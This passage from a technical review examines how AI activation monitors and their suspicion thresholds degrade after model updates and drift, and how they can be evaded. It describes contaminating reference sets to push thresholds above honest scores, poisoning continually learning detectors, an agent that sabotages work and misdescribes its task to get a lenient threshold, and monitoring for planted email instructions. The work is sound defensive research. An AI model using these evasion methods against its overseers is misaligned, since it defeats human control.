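Duan (2026) ran a larger set of tests on loss of ranking in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan trained linear probes on two instruction-following models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes were trained to recognise harmful requests, recognise high-stakes situations, find personal information, or tell unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones that resemble them. Using six layers and five training samples for each task, Duan completed 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and sample.

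Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA. Duan tested the added LoRA weights both as a separate component and merged into the model, and also tested QLoRA, which applies the method to a quantised model. The results were:

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
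|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, and it evidently leaves the activations mostly unchanged too. Separate and merged LoRA gave nearly identical results, so the damage from fine-tuning comes from the change in weights rather than from how the operator serves the model.

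Duan also recorded detection at fixed false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. The table gives the median change for each monitor over all updates, including the mostly harmless quantisation:

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
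| Unsafe XSTest prompts | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The monitor for personal information was by far the most fragile as measured by AUROC. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor for high-stakes situations had the largest drop in detection, although its AUROC fell by only 0.014. The 1% figures are rough because Duan tested each monitor on at most about 150 honest examples, and 1% of 150 is one or two prompts.

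Fine-tuning usually preserved the information that the probes rely on. In 42 combinations where Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, the new probe recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. The old probe used a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless less well after fine-tuning.

### Why the studies disagree about which monitors are stale

Duan counts a monitor as stale if its AUROC starts at 0.75 or more and either falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Shire and Kim applied this definition to their 18 cells and found no stale monitors, even though 11 of the thresholds had failed closed or open. The two studies mostly measure different things. Duan tests whether harmful prompts still score above honest ones, while Shire and Kim test whether a fixed threshold still flags the intended share of honest prompts.

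A monitor can fail either test and pass the other. If all scores in the normal example fall by 0.5, the AUROC doesn't change, but the monitor fails open and detection drops to 57%. If honest scores don't change and the mean of the harmful scores falls from 3 to 2, the false-positive rate stays at 1%, so a check on honest outputs would miss the failure. But the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92, which makes the monitor stale by Duan's definition, and detection drops to 37%.

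Duan's detection figures don't fill the gap between the studies because they are for a 1% false-positive rate, not the old threshold. They therefore leave out whatever an operator loses by keeping that threshold.

The difference also affects repairs. Duan used unlabelled prompts to map the updated model's activations back onto the old model's. Judged by AUROC, this repaired all 111 stale combinations in a set of 216. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their own cells and kept the old threshold. In the first phase, the false-positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all nine cells with one kind of map and in six of the nine with the other.

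The studies also disagree about AUROC itself, so different measures don't fully explain the disagreement. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral with LoRA, the AUROC fell by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA tests. According to Shire and Kim, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found larger losses, with average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points for standard probes after LoRA. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested models further trained on another model's outputs. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the old probes changed by no more than about 0.01.

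Shire and Kim leave the discrepancy unexplained, since the studies used different models, data, tasks and amounts of training. Some differences in design probably contributed. Duan's results cover six layers of each model, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use only the layer where the probe worked best before the update. They also saw larger losses at other layers, up to 0.106. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens, which may be more stable. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token in their second phase, the largest fall in AUROC grew from 0.004 to 0.048, just below Duan's limit.

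Nearly all of these results are for probes that read requests. In a small comparison covering 12 combinations, Duan also tested probes that read the model's response. After the updates, AUROC fell by 0.082 for the response probes and by 0.030 for the request probes, so monitors that score a model's own outputs may lose more from an update than the main results suggest.

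## Thresholds that are updated over time

When a threshold no longer matches its budget, the operator can reset it using newer scores, which may come from a stored set of honest outputs, fresh outputs from a trusted source, or live traffic. Resetting usually corrects the false-positive rate, but it also lets anyone who can influence the reference (the set of outputs from which the operator calculates the threshold) influence the threshold.

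### Stored and fresh honest outputs

After a model release, the operator can run the stored calibration set through the updated model, sort the new scores and set the threshold at the same rank as before. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored benign prompts in the nine cells of their first phase, and the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its 1% target. With 1,000 fresh prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02. Like the rate check described earlier, the reset needs no new labels.

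Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but the detection rate can still change. After Mistral's update from base model to instruct model, the reset monitor flagged 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. In most of the other cases, detection was close to its earlier level or above it. But if harmful scores fall and honest scores stay the same, a reset leaves the threshold where it was and can't recover any lost detection.

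A stored set shows how the new model scores old work, so it won't reflect a new kind of customer. Fresh honest outputs will reflect one if they come from the monitor's actual users. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting the threshold on prompts from another population left the rate off target. Karne's thresholds from two chatbot collections showed how large the difference between populations can be.

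Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, tested the effect of skipping the rescoring. Their system answers multiple-choice questions by returning every candidate answer whose score is at or below a threshold. It misses when the correct answer scores above the threshold, so a correct answer corresponds to an honest output and a miss to a false alarm. The target was a 10% miss rate. When a smaller model replaced a larger one, the miss rate was 8.9% with a threshold set from the new model's scores and 15.4% with one set from the old model's scores. When the larger model replaced the smaller one, the threshold from the old model's scores was too loose, and the miss rate was 5.4% instead of 7.5%. With a pair of older models, the choice made almost no difference (13.1% against 13.7%), probably because the two models' scores were on similar scales.

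Frequent resets weaken the high-probability guarantees described earlier. Dubey and Huo calculate that with 100 independent thresholds, each certified at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one breaks its limit is 99.4%. Dividing the 5% equally among the 100 lowers that chance to below 5%, but for a 1% budget it raises the minimum calibration set from 299 honest outputs to 757. Dubey and Huo also count discarded attempts toward the total, since an operator could otherwise keep drawing new calibration sets until one gave a convenient threshold.

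### Live traffic

A rolling quantile needs no trusted set. The operator takes the most recent outputs, perhaps the last 10,000, and puts the threshold where it flags the top 1% of them. The threshold then follows any drift, including changes in the mix of honest work. But the harmful outputs in the traffic use up part of the 1%. In the normal example with a harmful mean of 3, the results are:

| Harmful share of traffic | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection |
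|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.36 | 0.93% | 74% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.006% | 20% |

The monitor flags 1% of traffic in every row, so the flag rate can't serve as a warning. When 5% of traffic is harmful, a monitor that flags 1% of all traffic can catch at most a fifth of the harmful traffic, even with perfect scores.

Shire and Kim tested a closely related method. They measured what share of 1,000 unlabelled prompts the old threshold flagged before the update, then chose a new threshold that flagged the same share afterwards. With 1% harmful prompts both times, the false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection was only 21% to 23% in the seven Aegis cells and about 32% in the two WildGuardMix cells. When it rose to 25%, detection was below 7% in every cell. Most of this follows from the fixed share of flagged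 prompts. On Aegis, the old threshold flagged 1% of benign prompts and about 40% of harmful ones, which is roughly 1.4% of traffic when 1% is harmful. If 5% of traffic is harmful, flagging 1.4% can catch at most 28% of the harmful prompts.

Another repair keeps the threshold and rescales the probe's inputs to the average and spread of recent prompts. On live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, this gave a false-positive rate about 5 to 24 times its target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of nine cells. The probe's original scale came from training data that was half harmful, so an average honest prompt lay well to the harmless side of the centre. Recentring on mostly honest traffic moves that prompt to the centre and raises its score. When the team rescaled on a half-harmful set instead, the rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target.

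### Adaptive conformal inference

The methods described so far recalculate the threshold from a batch of scores. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts it after every observation. It was designed for forecasts that give a range of values, where an error is an outcome outside the range. For a monitor, an error is a flag on an honest output.

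The operator keeps a working rate αₜ, which starts at the budget α, and sets the threshold so that it flags a share αₜ of the calibration scores. After each honest output, the working rate changes:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged the output and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. A false alarm lowers the working rate and so raises the threshold. An honest output that passes does the opposite, but by much less. With a 1% budget, it takes 99 passes to undo one false alarm, so the two effects balance when the monitor flags 1% of honest outputs.

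Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With that value, a 1% budget and normally distributed calibration scores, five honest outputs might change the threshold like this:

| Honest output | Working rate | Threshold | Flagged? | New working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | 2.33 | No | 1.005% |
| 2 | 1.005% | 2.32 | Yes | 0.510% |
| 3 | 0.510% | 2.57 | Yes | 0.015% |
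| 4 | 0.015% | 3.62 | No | 0.020% |
| 5 | 0.020% | 3.54 | No | 0.025% |

Two false alarms in a row cut detection of harmful outputs with a mean score of 3 from 75% to 27%. A third would take the working rate below zero, and the monitor would flag nothing until nearly 100 honest outputs had passed. The step size suited Gibbs and Candès because their target was 10%, where one error lowers the working rate only to 9.55%. A step of 0.0005 would be steadier for a 1% target but would follow real drift more slowly.

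The method's main attraction is a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution changes. After T honest outputs,

|(1/T) Σ errₜ − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof uses the fact that the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the rate falls below zero, the monitor flags nothing, so the rate has to rise, and if it goes above one, the monitor flags everything, so the rate has to fall. The rate's net change is γ times the sum of α − errₜ, so that sum is bounded too, and dividing by T gives the result.

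In the example above, the bound is 199/T. After 1,000 honest outputs, it allows the average false-positive rate to be almost 20 percentage points off target. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 points takes 199,000 outputs, and the smaller step of 0.0005 would need ten times as many. These are worst cases, and Gibbs and Candès show that a good starting value reduces the error. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a monitor that raises no false alarms for months and then far too many can satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover detection.

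Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate, aiming for 90% of outcomes to fall inside the forecast range. A fixed version sometimes missed this target by a wide margin, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's error rate, averaged over two-year periods, varied no more than it would if errors were independent and had a constant 10% probability. Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares in the main comparison from a set of 12 because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

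### The labels that an update needs

A share-price forecaster learns the actual price the next day, whether or not the forecast was right. But a monitor's operator learns whether an output was honest only by auditing it, and many operators audit only the outputs that the monitor flags. These operators know which flags were false alarms, but not which unflagged outputs were honest.

With a false-positive budget, this gap has little effect while harmful outputs are rare. The operator can count every unflagged output as honest. In the example above, a missed harmful output then raises the working rate by 0.005 percentage points, which slightly lowers the threshold. Errors in auditing flagged outputs matter more. If an auditor mistakenly clears a harmful output, the rule counts a correct flag as a false alarm and raises the threshold.

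Because of this gap, an operator cannot control the miss rate in the same way. Suppose the target is to miss 10% of harmful outputs. The rule should raise the threshold a little after each harmful output that the monitor catches and lower it a lot after each one it misses. An operator who audits only flagged outputs sees only the catches, so every update raises the threshold until the monitor catches nothing.

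Rolling quantiles depend on the same labels. Excluding every flagged output to try to keep harm out of the reference also removes the highest honest scores. Each new threshold then also flags the top 1% of the honest outputs that the last one passed. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.99% after one update and to about 10.5% after ten. Putting audited false alarms back into the reference prevents this. To learn the miss rate, the operator also has to audit some unflagged outputs, chosen without regard to their scores.

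### Contaminated references

At a 1% budget, the ten or so highest scores in a reference of 1,000 items determine the threshold. If ten harmful outputs get into the reference and outscore every honest one, they use up the whole budget, and the new threshold lies above all the honest scores.

Shire and Kim measured how much contamination lowers detection in a deliberately unfavorable case. With a clean reference, the reset monitors flagged between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts. When harmful prompts made up 1% of the 1,000 reference items, the monitors flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of them. In four of the nine cells, contamination of 0.5% lowered detection by ten percentage points. Harmful outputs that enter the reference by accident would usually lower detection less. In the normal example, ten average harmful outputs with a mean score of 3 would lower it from 75% to about 63%, as in the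 table for live traffic.

A larger reference set raises the number of contaminating items needed to defeat the threshold, but not the share. With 100,000 items and a 1% false-positive budget, 1,000 high-scoring items use up the budget. The smaller the budget, the smaller the share needed. Choosing a more cautious rank to protect against sampling error reduces the share further. With 1,000 honest outputs, the same 1% budget and 95% confidence, the threshold is the fifth highest score, so five items are enough.

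Thresholds updated from live traffic tolerated slightly more contamination in Shire and Kim's tests. They still flagged 15% to 49% of harmful prompts at 1% contamination, but less than 2% at 2% contamination. This makes sense because the old threshold had flagged about 14 to 17 of the 1,000 traffic prompts instead of ten. The repair that maps new activations back onto old ones resisted contamination much better. At up to 1% contamination, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases, presumably because the map depends on all 1,000 items rather than just the highest scores. But this repair often left the false-positive rate off target even without contamination.

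An operator could get some of the same resistance by calculating the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the reference. Suppose ten stray items with a score of 5 join 990 normally distributed honest scores. The usual rule raises the threshold to 5, and detection falls to 2%. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean rises only to 2.64, and detection falls to 64%. But this method assumes that honest scores have a normal upper tail. If the real tail is longer, the monitor will exceed its budget even with a clean reference.

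### How far an adversary can move a detector that keeps learning

A detector that updates continually gives an adversary many chances to influence it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much an adversary can influence a simple detector used in computer security. The detector keeps the average of the data it has accepted, called the centroid, and flags any new point further than a radius r from it. Each point it accepts moves the centroid slightly. In their analysis, the adversary knows how the detector works and can add data but can't change existing data.

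The answer depends on how much the detector remembers. Let n be the number of points it starts with, i the number the adversary adds, and D the distance the centroid has moved, measured in radii. If the detector keeps everything,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it keeps a fixed window of n points, the most damaging attack achieves

D = i/n

For n = 1,000, the adversary needs about this many points:

| Distance moved | Full memory | Window of 1,000 |
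|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping every past point is much safer because each new point counts for less as the data accumulate. For the same reason, the detector eventually stops following legitimate changes, even though it was updated in order to follow them. Changing which old point leaves the window doesn't help. Dropping the oldest point or a random one gives the same straight-line growth, and in simulations, dropping the point most similar to the new one did too.

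These figures assume that the adversary supplies all the new data. If the adversary supplies only a share v and the rest is honest, the expected distance never exceeds

v / (1 − v)

An adversary who supplies a tenth of the data can move the centroid by at most 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts, because honest data keep pulling it back. If the adversary supplies half the data, the limit is one radius. The result assumes that the honest data don't drift and that the detector accepts all of them. Kloft and Laskov later drop the second assumption and add another limit, under which the detector stops learning when its false-positive rate gets too high. They conclude that external limits of this kind can make the attack arbitrarily difficult.

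Their detector learns an average, while a suspicion threshold is usually a high quantile, so the bounds don't apply to it directly. The quantile is also more fragile. Contamination of 1% can move the centroid by at most 0.01 radii in expectation, but in Shire and Kim's tests the same share nearly disabled the monitors.

### Changes that adaptation hides

Even with a clean reference, updating the threshold can reduce detection without drawing attention. Suppose honest scores in the normal example rise by 1 while the harmful mean stays at 3. With the threshold fixed at 2.33, the false-positive rate rises to 9.2%, and somebody will investigate the increase. An adaptive threshold instead moves up to 3.33, which keeps the false-positive rate at 1%. Detection falls from 75% to 37%, but the flag rate barely changes.

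*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the adaptive update with a statistical test. Both add up the same evidence, each error minus the permitted error rate. The test reports a violation when the total gets large enough, while the adaptive update uses the evidence only to move the threshold.

Dubey and Huo ran both approaches on the same scores from a small Qwen model. After 500 questions on mixed subjects, they switched to questions on a single subject. An online conformal method adjusted its threshold throughout to keep the miss rate near 10%, while their own system kept its threshold fixed and ran an alarm:

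| Questions after the switch | Misses, adaptive threshold | Misses, fixed threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still mixed | 10.1% | 12.6% | No |
| Business | 9.7% | 6.7% | No |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 23.6% | Yes |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 48.6% | Yes |

An operator who looked only at the adaptive system's miss rate would hardly notice that the switch to philosophy questions had broken the original calibration. The adaptive system kept that rate steady by returning almost nine of the ten possible answers, while the fixed threshold returned fewer than six. The adaptive system also returned almost nine before the switch, so the experiment clearly shows that adaptation can hide a change but gives little evidence of how much adaptation reduces usefulness.

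The alarm works like a bet. It starts with one unit of wealth and stakes part of it on each labelled observation:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(errₜ − b))

Here b is the highest error rate the operator accepts and λ is the stake. With b = 1% and λ = 2, each false alarm multiplies the wealth by 2.98 and each honest output that passes multiplies it by 0.98. If the true false-positive rate is 1% or less, the wealth isn't expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true rate rises to 3.4%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 170 honest outputs. Dubey and Huo set b at an upper confidence limit for the error rate, because a threshold set from a small sample can exceed the accepted error rate before any drift occurs.

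The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where a separate check had found the shift harmful. It never went off in the 222 runs where the shift was harmless or absent. Each subject had only 30 questions, which the runs reused many times, so the experiment tests the alarm more than the model. The alarm was less reliable at detecting small increases. In simulations with a limit of 10%, it caught a rise to 12.3% in 60% of runs and to 14.6% in 99%.

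An alarm that reacts only to too many false positives misses the more dangerous failure, in which the monitor fails open and flags too little. The operator can add a second bet that gains when false positives are too rare, but it works more slowly. If the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.24%, the bet's wealth takes about 710 honest outputs to reach 20 even with the best stake, roughly four times as long as for the rise to 3.4%.

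### Defences

The reference needs protection first, and Shire and Kim advise keeping the stored prompts where no attacker can change them. It is just as important that fresh outputs come from a known source, which might be the company's own staff or customers it has vetted. These people may not work like the average user, so the threshold can end up flagging slightly more or fewer outputs than budgeted. An operator can also test each new threshold on a second honest set from a different source. On 1,000 clean prompts, a correct 1% threshold should flag about ten, and the chance that it flags none is about 0.004%. A threshold that contamination has pushed above every honest score would flag none or almost none.

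A limit on how far each update can move the threshold gives the operator time to notice a problem. The total movement has to be limited too, because ten weekly rises of 0.1 are enough to halve detection in the normal example. The limit should apply to the threshold and not only to the working rate, since one step of adaptive conformal inference moved the threshold from 2.57 to 3.62 in the worked example. If honest scores really have jumped after a model release, a strict limit will make the monitor interrupt too many honest users until someone approves a larger change. Only rises reduce detection, so an operator could let the threshold fall automatically and require approval for large rises.

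A separate drift test prevents adaptation from hiding a change. The operator can let the adaptive threshold make the decisions while an alarm keeps counting how often honest outputs exceed the old threshold. Dubey and Huo's alarm can also continue across planned resets, comparing each new threshold with that threshold's own limit without restarting from one unit. When they replaced the model while the questions were changing, the alarm still went off in more than 92% of runs.

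Alarms like this can be combined with limited adaptation. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adapts to mild changes in its inputs and raises an alarm about severe ones. One example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well, the system gives those cases more weight and raises no alarm. If the patients are much older than any it has data for, reweighting can't help and the alarm goes off. The alarm also goes off if a new microbe changes the risk for patients of the same age. A second test that uses only the inputs helps to tell these causes apart.

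Timans and colleagues test many candidate thresholds at once and drop each one when its error rate is too high. If none remains, the scorer needs replacing. They demonstrate this on image classification by gradually adding images of a kind the model hadn't seen. Their error rate includes both false alarms and misses, so the method needs the true label after every decision. An operator who audits only flagged outputs doesn't have labels for the rest.

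None of the tests on honest outputs can detect a change that lowers only the harmful scores. To detect such changes, Shire and Kim tried a check in which the operator would keep a small set of labelled harmful prompts secret, with 47 to 99 for each category of harm, and rescore them after each update. In their tests of tampered updates, eight models had lost at least ten percentage points of detection in one category, both at the old threshold and after a reset. The check flagged all eight. They designed it after seeing the results of those tests, and no attacker tried to get around it. It also protects only the categories of harm that the secret prompts cover.

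## Separate thresholds for separate tasks

Each threshold described so far applies to every task. Honest outputs look more suspicious in some tasks than in others, so a pooled threshold can meet its 1% budget overall while flagging far too much in one task and almost nothing in another. The Gemini probe described earlier flagged ordinary short requests and honest cybersecurity questions at rates that differed almost tenfold.

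Suppose half of a system's honest outputs are office work and half are security research. Honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both tasks, but their mean is 0 in office work and 2 in security research. The pooled 1% threshold t solves

½ [1 − Φ(t)] + ½ [1 − Φ(t − 2)] = 0.01

which gives about 4.05. The monitor then flags 2% of honest security research and roughly one in 40,000 honest office outputs, so nearly all the false alarms fall on the security researchers. A harmful output in office work with a mean score of 3 triggers a flag about 15% of the time. With office work's own 1% threshold of 2.33, it would do so 75% of the time.

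The next table varies the distance between the two honest means. On average, harmful outputs score 3 above the honest mean for their task.

| Honest mean in security research | Pooled threshold | False-positive rate, office and security | Detection, office and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.0%, 1.0% | 75%, 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.4%, 1.6% | 64%, 80% |
| 1 | 3.08 | 0.1%, 1.9% | 47%, 82% |
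| 2 | 4.05 | 0.003%, 2.0% | 15%, 83% |

Detection falls much more in office work than it rises in security research. It can fall even when the suspicious-looking task is uncommon. If security research with a mean of 2 makes up only a tenth of honest traffic, the pooled threshold is about 3.31, and detection in office work is 38%.

An adversary who knows the cutoff and can work in either task will choose office work. If each unit of harm adds one to the average score, as before, the adversary can expect to get 2.57 units of harm past the pooled threshold there, compared with 1.08 in security research. With separate 1% thresholds of 2.33 and 4.33, the expected harm is 1.26 in both tasks, and the total number of false alarms stays the same.

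### When users ask for copying

Xiao (*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, 2026) measured how unevenly false alarms can fall for one monitor, DonkeyRail. This public classifier compares an email agent's reply with ten stored emails and gives a higher score when the texts overlap more. It is meant to catch replies that pass on an instruction planted in one of those emails. But users also ask agents to quote emails or reuse templates, and an honest reply to such a request overlaps heavily with its source.

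The test used honest replies from two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, with 48 replies from each model in each of four tasks. At DonkeyRail's default threshold of 0.5, the false alarms were:

| Honest task | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Quotation | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Template reuse | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

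Luna's lower numbers are not a better result, because it often failed to copy the requested text. It completed only 30 of its 96 quotation and template tasks, and DonkeyRail flagged all 30. If an operator blocked every flagged reply, Sol's completed tasks would fall from 188 to 93.

In the new test, the overall false-positive rates were 36% for Luna and 51% for Sol. On DonkeyRail's original test data, Xiao counted 29 false alarms among 1,500 honest replies, or 1.9%. Half of the honest replies in the new test were to copying tasks, so its overall rates don't predict the rate for an office where people seldom ask for quotations.

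Xiao then set a new threshold for each model from 192 other honest replies, divided equally among the same four tasks. Each threshold sat just above the fourth-highest score, which allowed up to three false alarms. None occurred, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On the test replies, which used new request templates and new formats for the source emails, the new thresholds flagged 15 of 192 honest replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%). Because the templates and formats changed together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the extra alarms.

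At the higher threshold, the monitor also missed almost every harmful reply, meaning one that passed on an instruction that two later agents then followed. Luna wrote 19 such replies, and DonkeyRail flagged 11 of them at a threshold of 0.5 but only one at the new threshold. Sol wrote none, so it has no detection rate. In an earlier round, where calibration and test replies shared the same request templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies.

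Xiao didn't test separate thresholds, but the counts suggest that one for ordinary acknowledgements would help. All 19 harmful replies answered requests for an ordinary acknowledgement. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor caught 11 of them without flagging any of Luna's 48 honest acknowledgements. A threshold for acknowledgements alone could have stayed at 0.5, although with only 48 honest replies, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

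Separate thresholds would not have solved the problem in the copying tasks. At least 67 of Sol's 69 false alarms came from quotation and template reuse, since even the lower threshold flagged only two replies in the other tasks. A threshold just above the highest calibration score in each copying task can't be higher than the pooled one, so it would have raised at least as many false alarms on the new templates. An operator could set a higher threshold, but the monitor would then catch almost nothing in those tasks.

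The score also leaves out whether the user has permission to share the text. Xiao wrote 64 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request, stored contact and reply, but the policy allowed sharing in one and forbade it in the other. A monitor given only the text must classify both cases the same way, so it gets one case in each pair wrong at any threshold, while a monitor that is also given the policy can classify every case correctly.

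### Mondrian thresholds

Conformal methods can give each task its own guarantee. Statisticians call this the Mondrian approach, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles, because it divides the data into groups and calibrates within each one. Within each task, the operator uses the conformal rule described earlier, which adds one imaginary false alarm to the count. Provided that later honest outputs in the task resemble the calibration outputs, this gives

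P(flag | honest output in task g) ≤ α, for every task g

on average over possible calibration sets. A pooled conformal threshold guarantees only the average across all tasks. The Mondrian version needs no assumption about how the tasks differ or about the shape of their scores.

But each task needs its own sample of honest outputs. For a 1% budget, each task needs at least 99 outputs for the average guarantee and 299 for 95% confidence, as with a single threshold. An operator with 20 tasks who wants 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds are within budget needs 597 outputs per task, or 11,940 in total.

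With fewer than 99 outputs, the imaginary false alarm alone exceeds the budget, so no finite threshold satisfies the rule. The monitor then flags nothing in that task, however suspicious the output, which makes rare tasks attractive to an adversary. The operator could instead send every output from rare tasks to an auditor. A task with 0.5% of the traffic would use up half of a 1% overall budget, so this is feasible for one or two such tasks but not for ten. Merging rare tasks requires less auditing, but it can bring back the uneven protection of a pooled threshold.

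Dividing the data also lowers detection without any benefit when the tasks turn out to be alike. In the earlier normal example, the cautious rule gave a median detection rate of 73% with 10,000 honest outputs and 66% with 1,000. If ten tasks have the same distribution of honest scores, splitting the 10,000 outputs evenly among them lowers the median detection rate by seven percentage points.

The guarantee covers only the groups that the operator defined. Security research might include students' questions with low scores and malware analysis with high ones, and a single threshold for both would protect the students' conversations poorly. A task's threshold also becomes unreliable when conditions within the task change. Xiao's four tasks stayed the same between calibration and testing, but many new false alarms followed the introduction of new templates. Gao's AgentDojo test may be another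 example.

### Control of the task label

Separate thresholds depend on a label identifying each output's task. If an adversary can change the label, it will pick the task with the highest threshold. In the opening example, harmful office work has a mean score of 3 and is judged against a threshold of 2.33. If the adversary gets it labelled as security research, the threshold rises to 4.33 and detection falls from 75% to 9%.

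Separate thresholds are worse than one pooled threshold if the adversary can get a task falsely labeled. The adversary can expect to get a harm of 2.80 past the security threshold with a false label, compared with 2.57 past the pooled threshold and 1.26 past the office threshold with a true label. Separate thresholds reduce the exploitable gap only if the label is harder to influence than the score.

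A user can claim in a prompt to be a security researcher, and an AI agent that sabotages its work can misdescribe the task. A classifier that infers the task from the text therefore relies on words that the user or the agent chose. Labels from outside the conversation are harder to forge. Examples include a vetted customer account, the tool that an action calls, and the department that assigned the work. But a genuine security customer still gets the lenient threshold and can misuse it.

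The operator can apply the strictest plausible threshold whenever the label is in doubt. This protects against simple relabelling but causes more false alarms for honest users with unclear requests. At the office threshold of 2.33, the monitor flags 37% of honest security research outputs. If one in twenty security outputs has a doubtful label, the false-positive rate for security research rises from 1% to about 2.8%.

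### Separate probes for kinds of deception

Separate thresholds correct for differences between honest tasks, but harmful outputs also differ, and a score that detects one kind may miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried giving each kind of deception its own probe. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B as it processed simple factual statements, some true and some false, under an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Sixteen pairs of instructions targeted particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and concealment, and one more pair used generic wording.

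Across ten test sets, the generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which the team chose using held-out examples, had 0.721. Picking the best targeted probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but the team picked them after seeing the results, so some of the gain may be luck. The probe that did best on half of a test set also did best on the other half in 45% of trials.

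A fairer test used artificial conversations for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so the team could match the probe to the kind in advance. The matched probe beat the generic one for 12 kinds and ranked among the best three for eight. For evasion, the matched probe had an AUROC of 0.999, but many other probes also did well on that set. Natarajan and colleagues think the targeted probes partly detect a general intention to deceive, as well as their particular kinds of deception.

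The results include AUROCs but no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. Under the normal model, AUROCs of 0.689, 0.721 and 0.797 correspond to detection rates of about 5%, 7% and 12% at a 1% false-positive rate. Real scores may not follow that model, but the improvement in AUROC alone doesn't show that matched probes would catch most deception at that rate.

Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. An adversary can respond by deceiving in some other way. Running all 16 probes would cover more kinds, but if their false alarms didn't overlap, keeping the total false-alarm rate at 1% would limit each probe to about 0.06%. Many of the probes gave similar scores, so this limit could be higher, but adding those probes would also help less.

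The generic probe also flagged honest outputs on particular tasks, including harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Separate thresholds for fiction and role-play would reduce these false alarms, as long as users couldn't get the lenient threshold by calling a harmful request a story.

### Budgets weighted by stakes

Equal false-positive rates are not necessarily the best choice when harm is worse in some tasks than in others. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) studied a similar choice in a simulated water network. An attack does more damage when people are using more water, so the team let the detector's threshold vary over a 24-hour day.

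Their detector eventually notices every attack, and the threshold determines how soon. In the simulation, immediate detection came with a 95% false-positive rate, while a delay of 23 hours reduced the rate to 2%. The defender's loss has three parts:

loss = cost of false alarms + cost of threshold changes + damage before detection

The attacker knows the thresholds and chooses the starting hour that does the most damage. With a cost of 8 per false alarm and 10 per threshold change, the best fixed and varying thresholds gave these results:

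| | Fixed threshold | Varying threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| False alarms and threshold changes | 82.86 | 99.88 |
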